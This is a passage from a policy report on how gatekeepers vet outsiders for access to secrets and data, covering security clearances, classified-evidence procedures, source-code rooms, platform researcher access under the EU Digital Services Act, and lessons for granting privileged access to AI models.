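We can't judge from case histories whether these countries are typical. *Hands Off My Regime!* (Dupuy, Ron and Prakash, 2016) covers laws on foreign funding of NGOs in 153 low- and middle-income countries from 1993 to 2012, and found that 39 had adopted restrictive ones. It used event-history analysis to estimate how a country's chance of adopting such a law in a given year varied with conditions there. Countries that received more foreign aid were more likely to restrict funding, and the link was stronger after competitive elections.

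The study's explanation is that governments which have just survived a close election see foreign-funded NGOs as helping their opponents. A simpler explanation is that more aid brings more fraud, and so more regulation. That could account for the link with aid, but it is harder to see why fraud would become more urgent after a close election. The study supports the political explanation but does not prove it, because the data show only correlations. Elections also bring new legislative programmes, and a government under threat may tighten many laws at once.

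A second difficulty is that the text of a law is a poor guide to how it is used. Chaudhry and Heiss (2022), in *NGO Repression as a Predictor of Worsening Human Rights Abuses*, tested whether restrictions on NGOs help to forecast wider repression. Measures of how governments treated civil society improved the forecast, but the laws themselves added little. This doesn't show that restrictions cause wider repression, since a government may restrict NGOs because it already plans a crackdown. Still, anyone assessing a gatekeeper should look at its past decisions as well as its rules.

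*Silencing Their Critics* (Smidt, Perera, Mitchell and Bakke, 2021) compared government restrictions on domestic groups with public criticism by international human-rights organisations, which depend on those groups for information. Imposing a few restrictions was associated with more criticism, apparently because local groups mobilised against them, but criticism fell when governments combined many kinds. The countries with the most restrictions differ from the others in many ways, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the pattern suggests that watchdogs can adapt to one kind of restriction more easily than to several.

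The most useful study for designing a vetting scheme is *Who Survived?* (Dupuy, Ron and Prakash, 2015), which examined which NGOs remained in Ethiopia after a 2009 law kept those with more than 10% foreign funding out of human-rights work. Most "briefcase" NGOs, which existed mainly to collect grants, had disappeared, and so had most local human-rights groups. Other groups had survived by renaming themselves or changing their work. The government could truthfully claim that the law had removed sham NGOs, even though it had also removed the government's critics.

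### The case for registration

That result also partly supports the case for registration, because sham groups did exist. Most democracies register charities, and a public register helps donors spot fraud and reporters see who pays for a campaign. The European Court accepted in *Ecodefence* that transparency about NGO funding can be a legitimate aim. India's Supreme Court went further in *Noel Harper v. Union of India* (2022), upholding tighter rules on foreign donations and reasoning that nobody has an absolute right to receive them.

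The US Foreign Agents Registration Act, which Congress passed in 1938 to expose Nazi propaganda, uses a narrower criterion. It generally applies to people who act at the order, request or direction of a foreign principal, so receiving a foreign grant isn't enough. Some of its terms are vague, and Georgia's government presents its 2025 law as a copy of it, but the US act has helped to expose fronts. In November 2017 the company behind RT America, the US service of the Russian state channel RT, registered under the act. The correspondents who run the radio and television gallery in Congress then withdrew RT's credentials, and Russia retaliated by extending its own foreign-agent label to the media.

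American courts also accept ordinary conditions for press passes. In 2023 the White House resumed requiring accreditation by a press gallery in Congress or at the Supreme Court. Simon Ateba, a reporter who lost his pass as a result, sued in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (*Simon Ateba v. Karine Jean-Pierre*). He lost there and on appeal, where the D.C. Circuit held that limits on access to the press area need only be reasonable and viewpoint-neutral. The rule disadvantages reporters whom the galleries reject, but the president's staff don't make that decision.

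### Safeguards for a credential

A good way to tell an ordinary criterion from a controlling one is to ask what a rejected critic would have to change to qualify. If the critic could qualify only by changing their coverage or their cause, the credential has become a means of control. Sherrill would have had to stop being a physical danger, and a charity with missing accounts would have to file them, but AP would have had to change its style guide.

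The other safeguards mainly make such a criterion harder to disguise. The gatekeeper should publish the standard before anyone applies. Before removing access, it should notify the holder of the facts and hear the reply. It should then stick to the reasons it gave at the time, since a better reason first given in court, as in the CNN case, probably wasn't the real one. Renewal should be automatic unless the gatekeeper gives a reason to refuse, and the gatekeeper should set a deadline for missing paperwork before expelling anyone over it.

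Who decides also matters. The correspondents' association had less reason than the president to punish AP, though it had interests of its own and new outlets could reasonably complain that it favoured established ones. Appeals need to be just as independent, and quick. Sherrill waited eleven years for his ruling, and AP has spent most of its case under the exclusion it is challenging. The holder should therefore keep their existing access during an appeal unless there is a specific danger.

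The AP and Pentagon cases show a gap in this list. A gatekeeper can follow every rule about individual decisions and then abolish the seat or worsen access for the whole tier. Review therefore also has to cover changes to the scheme, including whom they hurt and whether they come soon after a ruling or an unwelcome story. Even then, the review depends on an independent reviewer. Russian organisations, for example, can challenge the foreign-agent label in court, but they rarely win.

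The safeguards for access to a private developer's models would have to come from a contract or a statute. They would also need to cover unannounced reductions in access. A reporter knows at once when her pass stops working, but a newsroom may not notice that its model has begun to refuse more requests, or may mistake the refusals for a technical fault.

Notice before removal is the one safeguard that works badly for AI access. If a thief may have taken over an account that can produce working exploits, a week's warning would give the thief a week to use it. The developer could instead suspend the dangerous abilities immediately, leave the recipient with the ordinary model, and give its reasons and a hearing within days. On low-risk tiers, it could nearly always give notice first.

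## How courts and legislatures let outsiders see secrets

Some systems let outsiders read secrets, even when they intend to use them against the owner. A defence lawyer can read secrets in a spying trial, and an expert hired by one company can examine a rival's software. A press pass, by contrast, only gets a reporter into a building, where officials still choose what to tell her. The systems that give direct access are the obvious models for letting people examine an AI company, and most have been in use long enough for their weaknesses to be known.

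### Security clearances

The modern US clearance system dates from an executive order of 1995. Lowell, Hayes-Deats and colleagues (2026), in *Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee Mark S. Zaid*, describe its rules on investigation, adjudication and appeals on behalf of a lawyer who lost his clearance. Other rules govern sponsorship, secrecy and later checks. The whole process has five steps:

1. Investigators look into the person's background, in more depth for more sensitive information. People can't apply on their own behalf, so an agency or contractor has to sponsor them.
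2. Trained adjudicators weigh the results under 13 headings, including foreign influence, money, criminal conduct and past handling of protected information. They look at the whole person, and resolve any doubt in favour of national security.
3. The person signs a non-disclosure agreement. Even then, they may see only what they have a "need to know" for their work.
4. Review continues for as long as the person holds the clearance. The government used to reinvestigate people every few years and now relies mainly on automated checks of criminal, financial and other records.
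5. An agency that refuses or revokes a clearance must explain why in as much detail as national security permits. The person can see the documents behind the decision, hire a lawyer, reply in writing and appeal.

The need-to-know rule would be useful for AI access because it separates whether someone is trustworthy from what they should get. A laboratory that studies spyware could pass every check and still have no need for a model that refuses fewer biology requests. The rule on doubt would be harmful because it requires adjudicators to accept wrongful rejections for the sake of safety. The system also generally requires US citizenship, which would exclude the exiled reporter.

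American courts rarely reconsider a clearance decision. Thomas Egan worked as a labourer at a naval base in Washington State that refitted nuclear-armed Trident submarines. The Navy refused him a clearance because of convictions for assault and illegal possession of a gun, two earlier convictions that he hadn't declared, and past drinking problems. Every job at the base required a clearance, so he lost his job. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which reviews dismissals of federal employees, and the Supreme Court had to decide whether the Board could review the Navy's refusal of the clearance.

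In *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, Justice Harry Blackmun (1988) wrote for the Court that the Merit Systems Protection Board could not review the Navy's reasons for denying an employee a security clearance. Nobody has a right to a clearance, which is only a prediction about whether a person might give away secrets, perhaps under pressure. The prediction can rest on things that are not the person's fault, such as close relatives in a hostile country. Blackmun reasoned that outsiders without expertise can't judge how much risk of error is acceptable. The Board could check only that the Navy had denied the clearance, that the job required one and that the Navy had followed its procedures.

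Blackmun quoted an earlier court's view that clearance decisions are "an inexact science at best". That uncertainty is a reason for courts to defer, because a judge would predict no better than the Navy, but it also lets an official hide a bad motive behind a prediction. The opinion left Congress free to allow more review. In *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, written for the Law Library of Congress, Fisher (2009) pointed out that the case began as a question about what Congress intended, yet officials often cite it to support broad and even unchecked presidential power.

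Later courts have applied *Egan* to decisions that were not formally about clearances. National Law Review's *Security-Clearance Decisions and Employment Claims in the Space and Defense Sectors* describes the case of Nathan Mowery, whom the CIA stopped processing for a post after a psychological evaluation. He alleged religious discrimination. Although the CIA said it had not formally denied him a clearance, a federal appeals court refused to hear the claim in 2022 because the evaluation had assessed whether he could be trusted with secrets.

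Members of Congress can see classified information without a security clearance because voters elected them, although their aides need clearances and the executive branch still controls much of what members see. Federal judges don't need clearances either. Requiring clearances for legislators and judges would let the executive choose which of them could check it. The same reasoning applies to a developer or agency that wants to run background checks on an appeal court's judges before giving them an AI tool.

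### Classified evidence in criminal trials

Defendants who had worked with secrets could once threaten to reveal them at trial, a tactic lawyers called "graymail", and prosecutors sometimes dropped a case to avoid the risk. The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 deals with this threat by making both sides settle before trial what they can use.

If the government asks, the judge must issue a protective order for the classified material the government gives the defence. The order typically requires the defence lawyers to hold clearances and to read the documents in a secure room. The government can also ask the judge, without the defence present, to let it delete details or provide a summary instead. The defence must then give notice of any classified information it expects to reveal. The judge holds a hearing to decide what is relevant and admissible. The hearing is closed if the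 Attorney General certifies that an open one would expose secrets. The government can offer a substitute for admissible material, such as a statement admitting the facts the material would prove. The judge accepts the substitute only if it gives the defendant substantially the same ability to make a defence.

If the judge rejects the substitute and the Attorney General still forbids disclosure, the judge usually dismisses the charges, but can instead drop only some of them or decide a disputed point against the government. In 1989 a judge dismissed the case against Joseph Fernandez, a former CIA station chief in Costa Rica accused of lying about the Iran-Contra affair, because the Attorney General would not release information that Fernandez needed for his defence.

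The same principle would suit a lawsuit against an AI company. The company could keep a test record secret, but the judge could then accept as fact the point that the other side wanted to prove with it. American civil courts can already do this when a party defies an order to produce evidence. A reporter has no such leverage, because a company that refuses her faces no court penalty.

One weakness of the Act is that the executive branch both prosecutes the defendant and decides whether the defendant's lawyer is fit to see the evidence. Defence lawyers have usually obtained clearance, but that depends on officials keeping the two jobs apart.

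### Special advocates in Britain

Britain uses a different arrangement when the government wants to rely on evidence that the other party may not see at all. Parliament created it in 1997, a year after the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Chahal v. United Kingdom* that a man facing deportation as a security threat had no effective way to challenge the secret case against him. A 2013 law extended it to ordinary civil claims.

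The government's law officers appoint a security-cleared barrister, called a special advocate, to represent the excluded person's interests. The advocate can talk freely with that person before reading the closed evidence, but afterward needs the court's permission to discuss the case with them. The advocate attends the closed hearings, questions the government's witnesses and argues for the release of more material.

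The ban stops an advocate from giving away a secret by accident, since even an innocent question can reveal what the government knows. It also prevents the advocate from consulting the person best able to answer the evidence. If a secret report places the excluded person at a meeting in Leeds on 3 May, the advocate can't ask that person where they were that day. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v. AF (No 3)* (2009), the House of Lords partly solved this by holding that a person under a control order, which restricted the movements of terrorism suspects, must be told enough about the allegations to give the advocate useful instructions.

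A newspaper could use a similar go-between to question an AI company's confidential test results. The go-between could tell whether the company's public statements matched the results, but might miss the importance of a detail that a reporter would recognise. The newspaper would therefore need at least a summary of the findings, and someone other than the company should decide how much it could include.

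### Source-code rooms

Companies have secrets too, and courts often need to show them to a competitor's lawyers. The federal court for Northern California, which covers Silicon Valley, publishes a model protective order that sorts such material into three tiers. Some of the competitor's employees may see documents in the first tier, "confidential". The second tier, "attorneys' eyes only", is generally closed to the people who run the competitor's business. The third tier is for source code, the text of a computer program.

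The company puts its code on a secured computer with no connection to the internet or other machines, in a locked room, often at its lawyers' offices. The other side's lawyers and approved experts can read and search the code during business hours, but can't copy it to a device. They may ask for paper copies of limited portions they need for court papers or testimony. They must keep those copies locked up and record everyone who inspects the code. The company may watch the reviewers, but only to make sure they aren't recording or copying anything.

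The model order also limits the company's power to veto an expert. The side that hires the expert discloses the expert's employer and recent clients, and the company then has a short period to object. If the two sides can't agree, the company must persuade the judge that the risk of harm outweighs the need for this expert. AI developers could copy this procedure directly. At present, a developer can reject an outside examiner by not replying to the request. Under a rule like this one, failing to object in time would count as approval.

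An optional clause bars people who have seen the most sensitive technical material from helping to write patents in the same field, usually for two years. Even people who intend to keep the secret can't forget it when they work on a rival's patent. An expert who had inspected a developer's unreleased model would have the same problem working for a competitor.

### The inspection of OpenAI's training data

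The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. To show that OpenAI had trained models on its articles, the newspaper needed to search the training data, which was too large to print and which OpenAI regarded as a trade secret. In a separate suit by book authors, OpenAI agreed to an arrangement much like a source-code room, with an offline computer at its San Francisco office, a visitor log and a ban on recording devices. For the *Times* and other newspapers, OpenAI set up two virtual machines (computers simulated in software) that the newspapers' lawyers and experts could use to run searches.

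In a letter to the court in November 2024, the newspapers' lawyers said that they and their experts had spent more than 150 hours on the searches since the start of that month. On 14 November, OpenAI engineers had erased the programs and search results that the newspapers had stored on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the data, but not the original folder structure and file names, which the newspapers needed to work out where their articles had gone into the models. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the deletion was deliberate. OpenAI answered that a change the newspapers had requested to the machine's settings had caused the problem, and that it didn't believe any files had been lost.

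Both accounts may be largely honest, but the episode still shows the danger of working on a machine that belongs to the other side. The inspection let outsiders search data that OpenAI had never published, but the newspapers' work was stored where OpenAI's engineers could delete it. The newspapers could complain to a judge only because they had already sued.

The US Senate's intelligence committee had a worse experience with the same arrangement. From 2009, its staff investigated the CIA's detention and torture of prisoners by reading agency documents on computers in a building the CIA provided. The CIA had agreed to stay out of the staff's part of the network, but in July 2014 its own inspector general found that five CIA employees had improperly gained access to it. The director apologised to the committee's leaders. If the CIA did this to senators who controlled its budget, a newspaper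 can't safely rely on a developer's promise not to look at its work.

### Breaches and leaks

During Apple's patent fight with Samsung, Apple handed over its licence agreement with Nokia for attorneys' eyes only. In 2012 Samsung's outside law firm, Quinn Emanuel, failed to black out all of the licence terms in an expert report, put the report on a file-sharing site, and sent instructions for reaching it to more than 50 Samsung employees, including licensing executives. The breach came to light in 2013, when Nokia reported that a Samsung executive had claimed in a negotiation to know the terms.

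In January 2014 a magistrate judge ordered the law firm to pay the costs Apple and Nokia had incurred over the breach, more than $2 million. He refused harsher penalties because the evidence that Samsung had deliberately exploited the information was only suspicion and inference. The leak came from a careless redaction by a respected firm that any vetting process would have approved. It was discovered only after more than a year, and even a long investigation couldn't establish what the recipients had done with the information.

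People with security clearances also leak. In October 2019, a little over four million people were eligible for access to US classified information. Five well-known leakers between 2010 and 2024 held clearances: Chelsea Manning, Edward Snowden, Reality Winner, Jack Teixeira and Asif Rahman. If the number of holders stayed near four million throughout those 15 years, there was one well-known leaker for every 12 million person-years of clearance. The true rate of leaking is much higher, since most leaks are small and many leakers are never caught. The harm also depends on how much one person can access. Manning alone copied hundreds of thousands of documents.

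Teixeira's case suggests that the later steps of a clearance deserve as much attention as the first investigation. He was a young computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard who posted intelligence reports to an online chat group. The Air Force's inspector general found that some of his superiors knew about his suspicious behaviour and did not fully report it. His job also gave him access to a network full of reports he had no need to read. An AI provider could make the same mistake if it vetted a newsroom thoroughly and then gave every employee access to everything.

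### The clearances withdrawn in 2025

In early 2025 President Trump used clearances to punish lawyers. He issued orders against Perkins Coie, WilmerHale, Jenner & Block and Susman Godfrey, law firms that had hired or represented people he opposed. CBS News' *DOJ asks appeals court to restore Trump's executive orders targeting law firms* reports that the orders suspended employees' clearances, restricted their access to federal buildings and officials, and required government contractors to disclose whether they had hired the firms. The White House withdrew an order against a fifth firm, Paul Weiss, after the firm promised, among other concessions, $40 million of free legal work for causes the administration supported. Other large firms settled before they received an order. According to the Associated Press' *Law firms urge appeals court to keep blocking Trump’s sanctions against them* (2026),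 the deals together committed them to free work worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

The four firms that sued all won in the trial courts. But an official may not care much about losing such a case, because the threat had already changed the behaviour of other firms, which settled without going to court.

Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents government whistleblowers, lost his security clearance in March 2025 along with others Trump perceived as enemies. In 2019 he had advised the whistleblower whose complaint led to Trump's first impeachment. Zaid's lawyers note that he was the only person named in the president's memorandum who had never worked for the federal government. He had used his clearance only to represent clients, and without it he couldn't read even the classified documents he had filed for them.

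In *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2025), Judge Amir Ali of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for Zaid. The government relied on *Egan*, but Ali said courts can review how a clearance decision was reached, though not its merits. No official had assessed whether Zaid was a security risk. The agencies had only acted on a list, and the government barely disputed that he was on it because of his clients. Ali found that the revocation probably violated Zaid's freedom of speech, his right to due process and his clients' right to choose their lawyer, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*. Zaid got his clearance back on 13 January 2026.

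Ali's distinction also gives a future administration a way to avoid losing such a case. It could have a security officer write an individual assessment of the next lawyer it wants to exclude, and the courts in Washington would then probably refuse to question that assessment. Ali's order left the government free to revoke Zaid's clearance again through the ordinary process, but according to Zaid's lawyers, it hadn't tried to do so by March 2026.

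A Florida case shows how little protection remains once an agency nominally follows its procedures. Kelli-Ann Reilly, a financial analyst at the FBI for 26 years, told her supervisor that the 2020 presidential election had involved irregularities. Within a month, she alleges, the FBI suspended her clearance, and investigators later questioned her about her political views. The judge found the allegations "profoundly troubling" but ruled in June 2026 that he had no power to hear them, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Plaintiff Can't Litigate Claim That "Security Clearance Process" Was Used* (2026). The appeals court above him treats even the early stages of a clearance investigation as unreviewable. Reilly's politics are far from those of Zaid's best-known client, so people on either political side can be left without a remedy.

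The revocations have continued. The Director of National Intelligence named 37 more people in August 2025. A year later the Pentagon revoked the clearance of Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary and critic of Trump, and accused him of revealing classified information about Air Force One, which he denies. His lawyer, Zaid, told Military Times' *Former Air Force secretary to join others in lawsuit against White House* (2026) that the Pentagon hadn't specified which information it meant and had communicated only through a social media post. Kendall plans to sue with others who have lost clearances. His case may be harder to win than Zaid's, because the government has given a security reason specific to him.

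The government appealed against the rulings for Zaid and the four firms. In March 2026 it moved to drop the law-firm appeals, then changed its mind a day later without explanation. The D.C. Circuit heard both sets of appeals in May. Much of Zaid's hearing was about whether a court could consider his case at all (Law & Crime, *Whistleblower attorney targeted by Trump appears before DC Circuit*). In the law firms' hearing, Judge Cornelia Pillard asked about a future Democratic president who revoked the clearance of every lawyer with a Republican client. The government's lawyer agreed that courts couldn't review that either, and said the remedies were impeachment, elections and new laws (Law & Crime, *Trump DOJ stuns opponent with defense of law firm executive orders*). The court's decision still seemed some way off on 19 November, when the firms' lawyer, Paul Clement, said he could imagine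 the administration going to the Supreme Court, particularly if the appeal judges were divided (Simson, 2026, *Law Firm Exec Order Case Could Go To High Court*).

If an AI access scheme required a US security clearance, the government could end access for a lawyer, an investigator or a civil-society group's only cleared expert by revoking that person's clearance, and the developer could truthfully say it had no control over the decision. A clearance might still be reasonable for someone who needs to see classified test results. For access to a commercial model, a developer or an independent intermediary can check identity and security practices without giving the executive branch a veto.

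### From secrets to capabilities

All these systems control what a person learns, while most privileged AI access expands what a person can do. A lawyer who has read a secret can't unlearn it, so the rules mainly aim to keep it from spreading. A developer can withdraw a model by closing the account, but can't know in advance what the model will produce. A judge can read a classified document before deciding whether the defence may have it, whereas a user whose model refuses fewer requests can ask for thousands of new things that no official has reviewed. Checks before access is granted are therefore less effective for AI, so developers have to rely more on limits and monitoring during use.

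The difference also makes the source-code room a weaker safeguard. A limit on printing protects a million-line program because a competitor can't do much with 20 pages of it. But a working exploit may fit on one page, and an expert may be able to memorise the idea behind it. An offline room would still help the spyware laboratory work safely with a less restricted model, since nobody there could attack a phone over the internet. It would not stop a dishonest employee from leaving with the method.

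Supervised rooms work best for a defined question that both sides already know about, because the inspector loses little if the company knows they are there. For example, an auditor can spend a week checking whether a company ran the safety tests it claims, and an expert witness for the appeal court can examine the relevant records and report to the judges.

A reporter who uses a company's reading room usually needs to keep her inquiry secret from the company. The company can see from the visitor log that she is interested, and from her searches why. If she is looking into an unreported accident, it can prepare its denial, or look for the employee who told her, before she has confirmed anything. Opening hours and advance booking also make the room impractical for a reporter who has to publish by evening. An independent intermediary could run the room and keep the searches from the company,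 though the company would still learn something if it had to supply a particular set of records.

The confidentiality rules fit journalism even worse. Lawyers, experts and special advocates may see secrets because they promise not to reveal them and risk their careers if they break that promise, whereas a journalist wants access in order to publish. A workable agreement would have to name the few details the journalist must withhold, such as instructions for getting past a safeguard, and let her publish everything else without the company's approval.

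## Vetting researchers for platform data, 2014 to 2026

Since 2014, social media companies, universities and regulators have tried several ways of deciding which academics may study platform data. These attempts are the closest precedent for vetted access to AI models, because a private company holds what outsiders need, and many of them want it to find out what harm the company does. Confidentiality rules suit academics better than reporters, because academics can publish their findings without revealing personal data.

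### Cambridge Analytica

In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, launched a personality quiz as a Facebook app. About 270,000 people installed it. At the time, Facebook let apps collect data about users' friends too, so the quiz gathered data on up to 87 million people, by Facebook's later estimate. Kogan's private company broke Facebook's rules for developers by passing personality scores and other data to the parent company of Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that worked on Republican election campaigns in the United States.

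The case damaged researchers' reputation, but Kogan hadn't used a scheme for researchers, and any developer could have built the same app. In May 2014 Facebook refused his app wider permissions under stricter new rules, but it let existing apps keep their old access for another year. In 2015 a university ethics committee refused to let him use the company's data for academic work, but he had already passed data on by then. A status test would have admitted him, since he was an academic at a famous university, whereas a limit on how many people's data one app could collect would have prevented most of the harm.

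Facebook learned of the transfer from *The Guardian* in December 2015, asked for the data to be deleted, and accepted written assurances. In March 2018 a former Cambridge Analytica employee told newspapers the full story, and Facebook quickly restricted the interfaces (APIs) that outside software uses to collect its data. It had already stopped apps from collecting friends' data in 2015, so the new restrictions mainly affected other material, including public posts that researchers studied. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes a shift from free scraping and private deals, before the Cambridge Analytica scandal, to a period in which platforms offer researchers less and less.

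### Social Science One

A month after the scandal broke, Facebook backed a scheme that Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford had designed to resolve a disagreement over publication. Facebook wouldn't share its data with academics who could publish whatever they found, but academics refused to let a company approve their papers.

Social Science One split the work between two groups of academics. A commission of senior academics signed non-disclosure agreements, found out what data Facebook had and chose what to request, but gave up the right to publish from it. Others then applied to use the chosen data, and the non-profit Social Science Research Council organised peer review of their proposals. Facebook had no veto over who got the data and no right to approve their papers. Charitable foundations with differing politics paid for the research, so Facebook didn't control the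 money.

The commission announced its first researchers in April 2019, more than 60 people at 30 institutions, but Facebook still hadn't delivered the main dataset. In August the foundations threatened to pull out. The data arrived in February 2020, almost two years after the launch, and covered 38 million web addresses that people had shared on Facebook. The company attributed the delay to privacy law and the difficulty of protecting users. It eventually added random noise to the counts (a method called differential privacy) so that nobody could work out what any one person had clicked. The privacy problems were serious, and Facebook spent a lot of engineering time on them, but the commission had no way to test whether they justified the delay and no power to set a deadline.

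In 2021 Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, noticed that the dataset didn't match figures in a report Facebook had just published. Facebook then admitted that it had left out about half of its US users, those whose political leanings it couldn't infer. The omission looks accidental, but it undermined studies of how political content spreads, and researchers couldn't have detected it from the dataset alone. Researchers still face this problem under newer European rules. Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS* reports that a European Commission official acknowledged at a Paris meeting in November 2026 that researchers need to check platforms' data against other sources, such as advertising registers and court documents.

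A newsroom with privileged access to an AI model would face a similar problem, because it couldn't tell whether the developer had given it the same model as a ministry. It could at least ask the same questions through an ordinary public account and compare the answers.

There is no public record of a leak by Social Science One's researchers. That is mild evidence in favour of vetting, but the noise added to the data also meant that a thief would have gained little.

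### Research without the company's permission

Some researchers avoided needing approval by collecting data themselves. At New York University, Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy built a browser extension that recorded the political advertisements volunteers saw on Facebook and the reasons Facebook gave for showing them. They published the results on a site called the Ad Observatory. Facebook told them to stop in October 2020. In August 2021 it disabled their accounts, which also cut off their access to its official advertising library and to CrowdTangle, a Facebook tool that showed which public posts were spreading.

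Facebook said it had to act because of a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The order was part of a 2019 settlement over Cambridge Analytica and other privacy failures, in which Facebook also paid $5 billion. Two days after Facebook disabled the accounts, the FTC's acting head of consumer protection wrote that the order didn't stop the company from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Facebook had a real concern, since the extension could pick up the names of advertisers who hadn't agreed to take part. But it had used a rule against careless data sharing to shut out people who were examining its advertising business, and it didn't restore their accounts after the FTC corrected it.

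Meta, Facebook's parent company, closed CrowdTangle, a tool journalists had used heavily, in August 2024, less than three months before a US presidential election. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, accepted academics and non-profit researchers. Most newsrooms couldn't apply because they are businesses. At the library's launch, an independent archive at the University of Michigan reviewed applications under an eligibility rule Meta had written. The European Commission had opened an investigation in April 2024, partly over CrowdTangle's planned closure. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* reported at the end of November 2026 that this part of the investigation was continuing.

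*Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) recounts that Twitter, now X, ended free access for academic researchers in 2023. X then banned scraping without its written consent, and in 2024 it set damages of $15,000 for every million posts that anyone collected in a day beyond its limit. In 2023 it also sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had reported a rise in hate speech on the platform, accusing the group of scraping and of using another organisation's login to a data service. Although a company can reasonably object to borrowed logins, the judge dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X mainly wanted to punish the group for its criticism. X appealed. Even when a lawsuit fails, a small group has to spend money and time defending itself, so the lawsuit can deter others who are planning similar research.

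### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to data from the very large online platforms that the Media Freedom Act also covers, and from search engines of the same size. Under Article 40, a national regulator decides who may see data that isn't public. To become a "vetted researcher", an applicant has to meet seven conditions:

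1. They belong to a research organisation.
2. They are independent of commercial interests.
3. They disclose who funds the research.
4. They can keep the data secure and confidential.
5. Their research needs the data, and the period of access, that they request.
6. They will study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as harm to elections, fundamental rights or children, or the platform's measures against those risks.
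7. They will publish their results free of charge.

Under the law, civil-society groups that do scientific research can count as research organisations. A newsroom would struggle to meet the first two conditions. The last condition would help distinguish the spyware laboratory from a spyware vendor.

The application procedure took effect in October 2025, when detailed rules known as the delegated act came into force. Researchers apply through an EU portal, either to the regulator in their own country or to the one where the platform has its European base. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, covers most of the large platforms, so its *Vetted Researcher Data Access* encourages EU researchers to apply in their own country. The researcher's own regulator gives only an opinion, and the platform's regulator decides, normally within 80 working days.

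If the regulator approves, it sends the company a formal request for the data. The company has 15 days to ask for changes, and can do so only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, particularly trade secrets. It must also suggest another way to meet the request, and the regulator then decides. The European Commission's rules let companies propose the technical arrangements for access, but the proposals don't bind the regulator. Researchers must keep meeting the conditions after they get access, which Mondaq calls unusual, and the regulator can end access if they don't.

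A company therefore can't object that the researcher is hostile. An AI developer could still cite trade secrets to oppose almost any request about its models, so the duty to offer an alternative would matter even more with AI.

Goanta and Iamnitchi filed their team's application on the day the portal opened. The team, two computer scientists and a lawyer at two Dutch universities, wanted TikTok's data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. In February 2026 the Irish regulator rejected the application because it failed five of the seven conditions. The team hadn't proved that they were university researchers, because they had sent documents in a language the regulator doesn't accept. They also hadn't justified the amount of data they requested, shown that their data security was adequate or established their commercial independence.

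Goanta and Iamnitchi had taken part in a pilot of the procedure and still got it wrong. They now advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers, security staff and data-protection officer from the start, but a laboratory with four employees has none of these. They nonetheless defend strict vetting because the data could reveal a great deal about Europe's weak points. They also admit that they applied before the regulators had published much of their guidance.

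Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They had approved none by 16 September, more than ten months after the portal opened. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports this in an attendee's account of a keynote by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. Ten months is early for a new legal procedure, and some applications were probably as incomplete as the Dutch one, but an election can take place in that time.

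### Enforcement against X

Article 40 also covers data that anyone can see on a platform but can't practically collect by hand. The company itself vets the researchers who request this data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, €40 million of it for obstructing this access. Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, describe the evidence in the decision. For five months after the duty began, X had no defined process for assessing applications and approved none. It later mentioned only three employees who reviewed them, all part-time. X would ask for more information on one point and then reject the applicant on another. It often took more than a month to answer researchers but gave them two weeks to reply.

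X accepted 4.7% of researchers' applications for data access in May 2024. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) presents this as X's general acceptance rate, but most of the figures for other months are redacted in the published decision.

The decision also undermines any claim that X was strict for security reasons, because the access researchers applied for was equivalent to a package that X sold to anyone for $5,000 a month. Weller made a similar point about platforms that call researchers careless with data while selling the same data to customers. Likewise, an AI developer that sells a capability to ordinary business customers with few questions can't plausibly cite risk as its reason for refusing the same capability to a newspaper.

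Researchers can also go to court. On 17 February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit, access to public data for research on risks around the Hungarian elections. The group had lost an earlier case about German elections because it waited too long to sue. Alvarado Rincón and her co-authors explain that German courts may refuse an urgent ruling to an applicant who waits more than a month or two. A company can therefore benefit from delay, because a researcher who spends that time answering its questions could lose the chance of an urgent ruling.

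The fine has led X to promise changes, but their effect isn't yet clear. In July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan to screen researchers faster, give them free data and stop forbidding eligible researchers to scrape. The Commission acknowledges in *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) that national regulators had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of how X proposed to audit it. X has six months to carry out the plan before an outside audit. In *X's Data Access Remedies*, Samuel (2026) cites a tracker of researchers' correspondence in which no applicant had received direct access from X, and notes that a court challenge could still change the rules.

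The same law will soon apply to an AI company. The Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, and National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026) gives January 2027 as the deadline for meeting the additional duties this brings. Researchers could then ask for data on, for example, how ChatGPT answers questions about elections. Article 40 doesn't entitle them to early access or to a model with fewer refusals.

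### The Five Safes and a proposed European intermediary

National statistics offices have given outsiders access to sensitive records for much longer than social media companies have. Many follow the "Five Safes", a set of rules that Britain's Office for National Statistics developed in the early 2000s. Each rule covers a different part of the risk, so a strong control on one part can make up for a weaker control on another.

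| Rule | In official statistics | A possible equivalent for AI access |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | The research has a lawful public purpose | The tier matches the work the applicant does |
| Safe people | Researchers complete training and accept penalties for misuse | Named staff get access, not the whole organisation |
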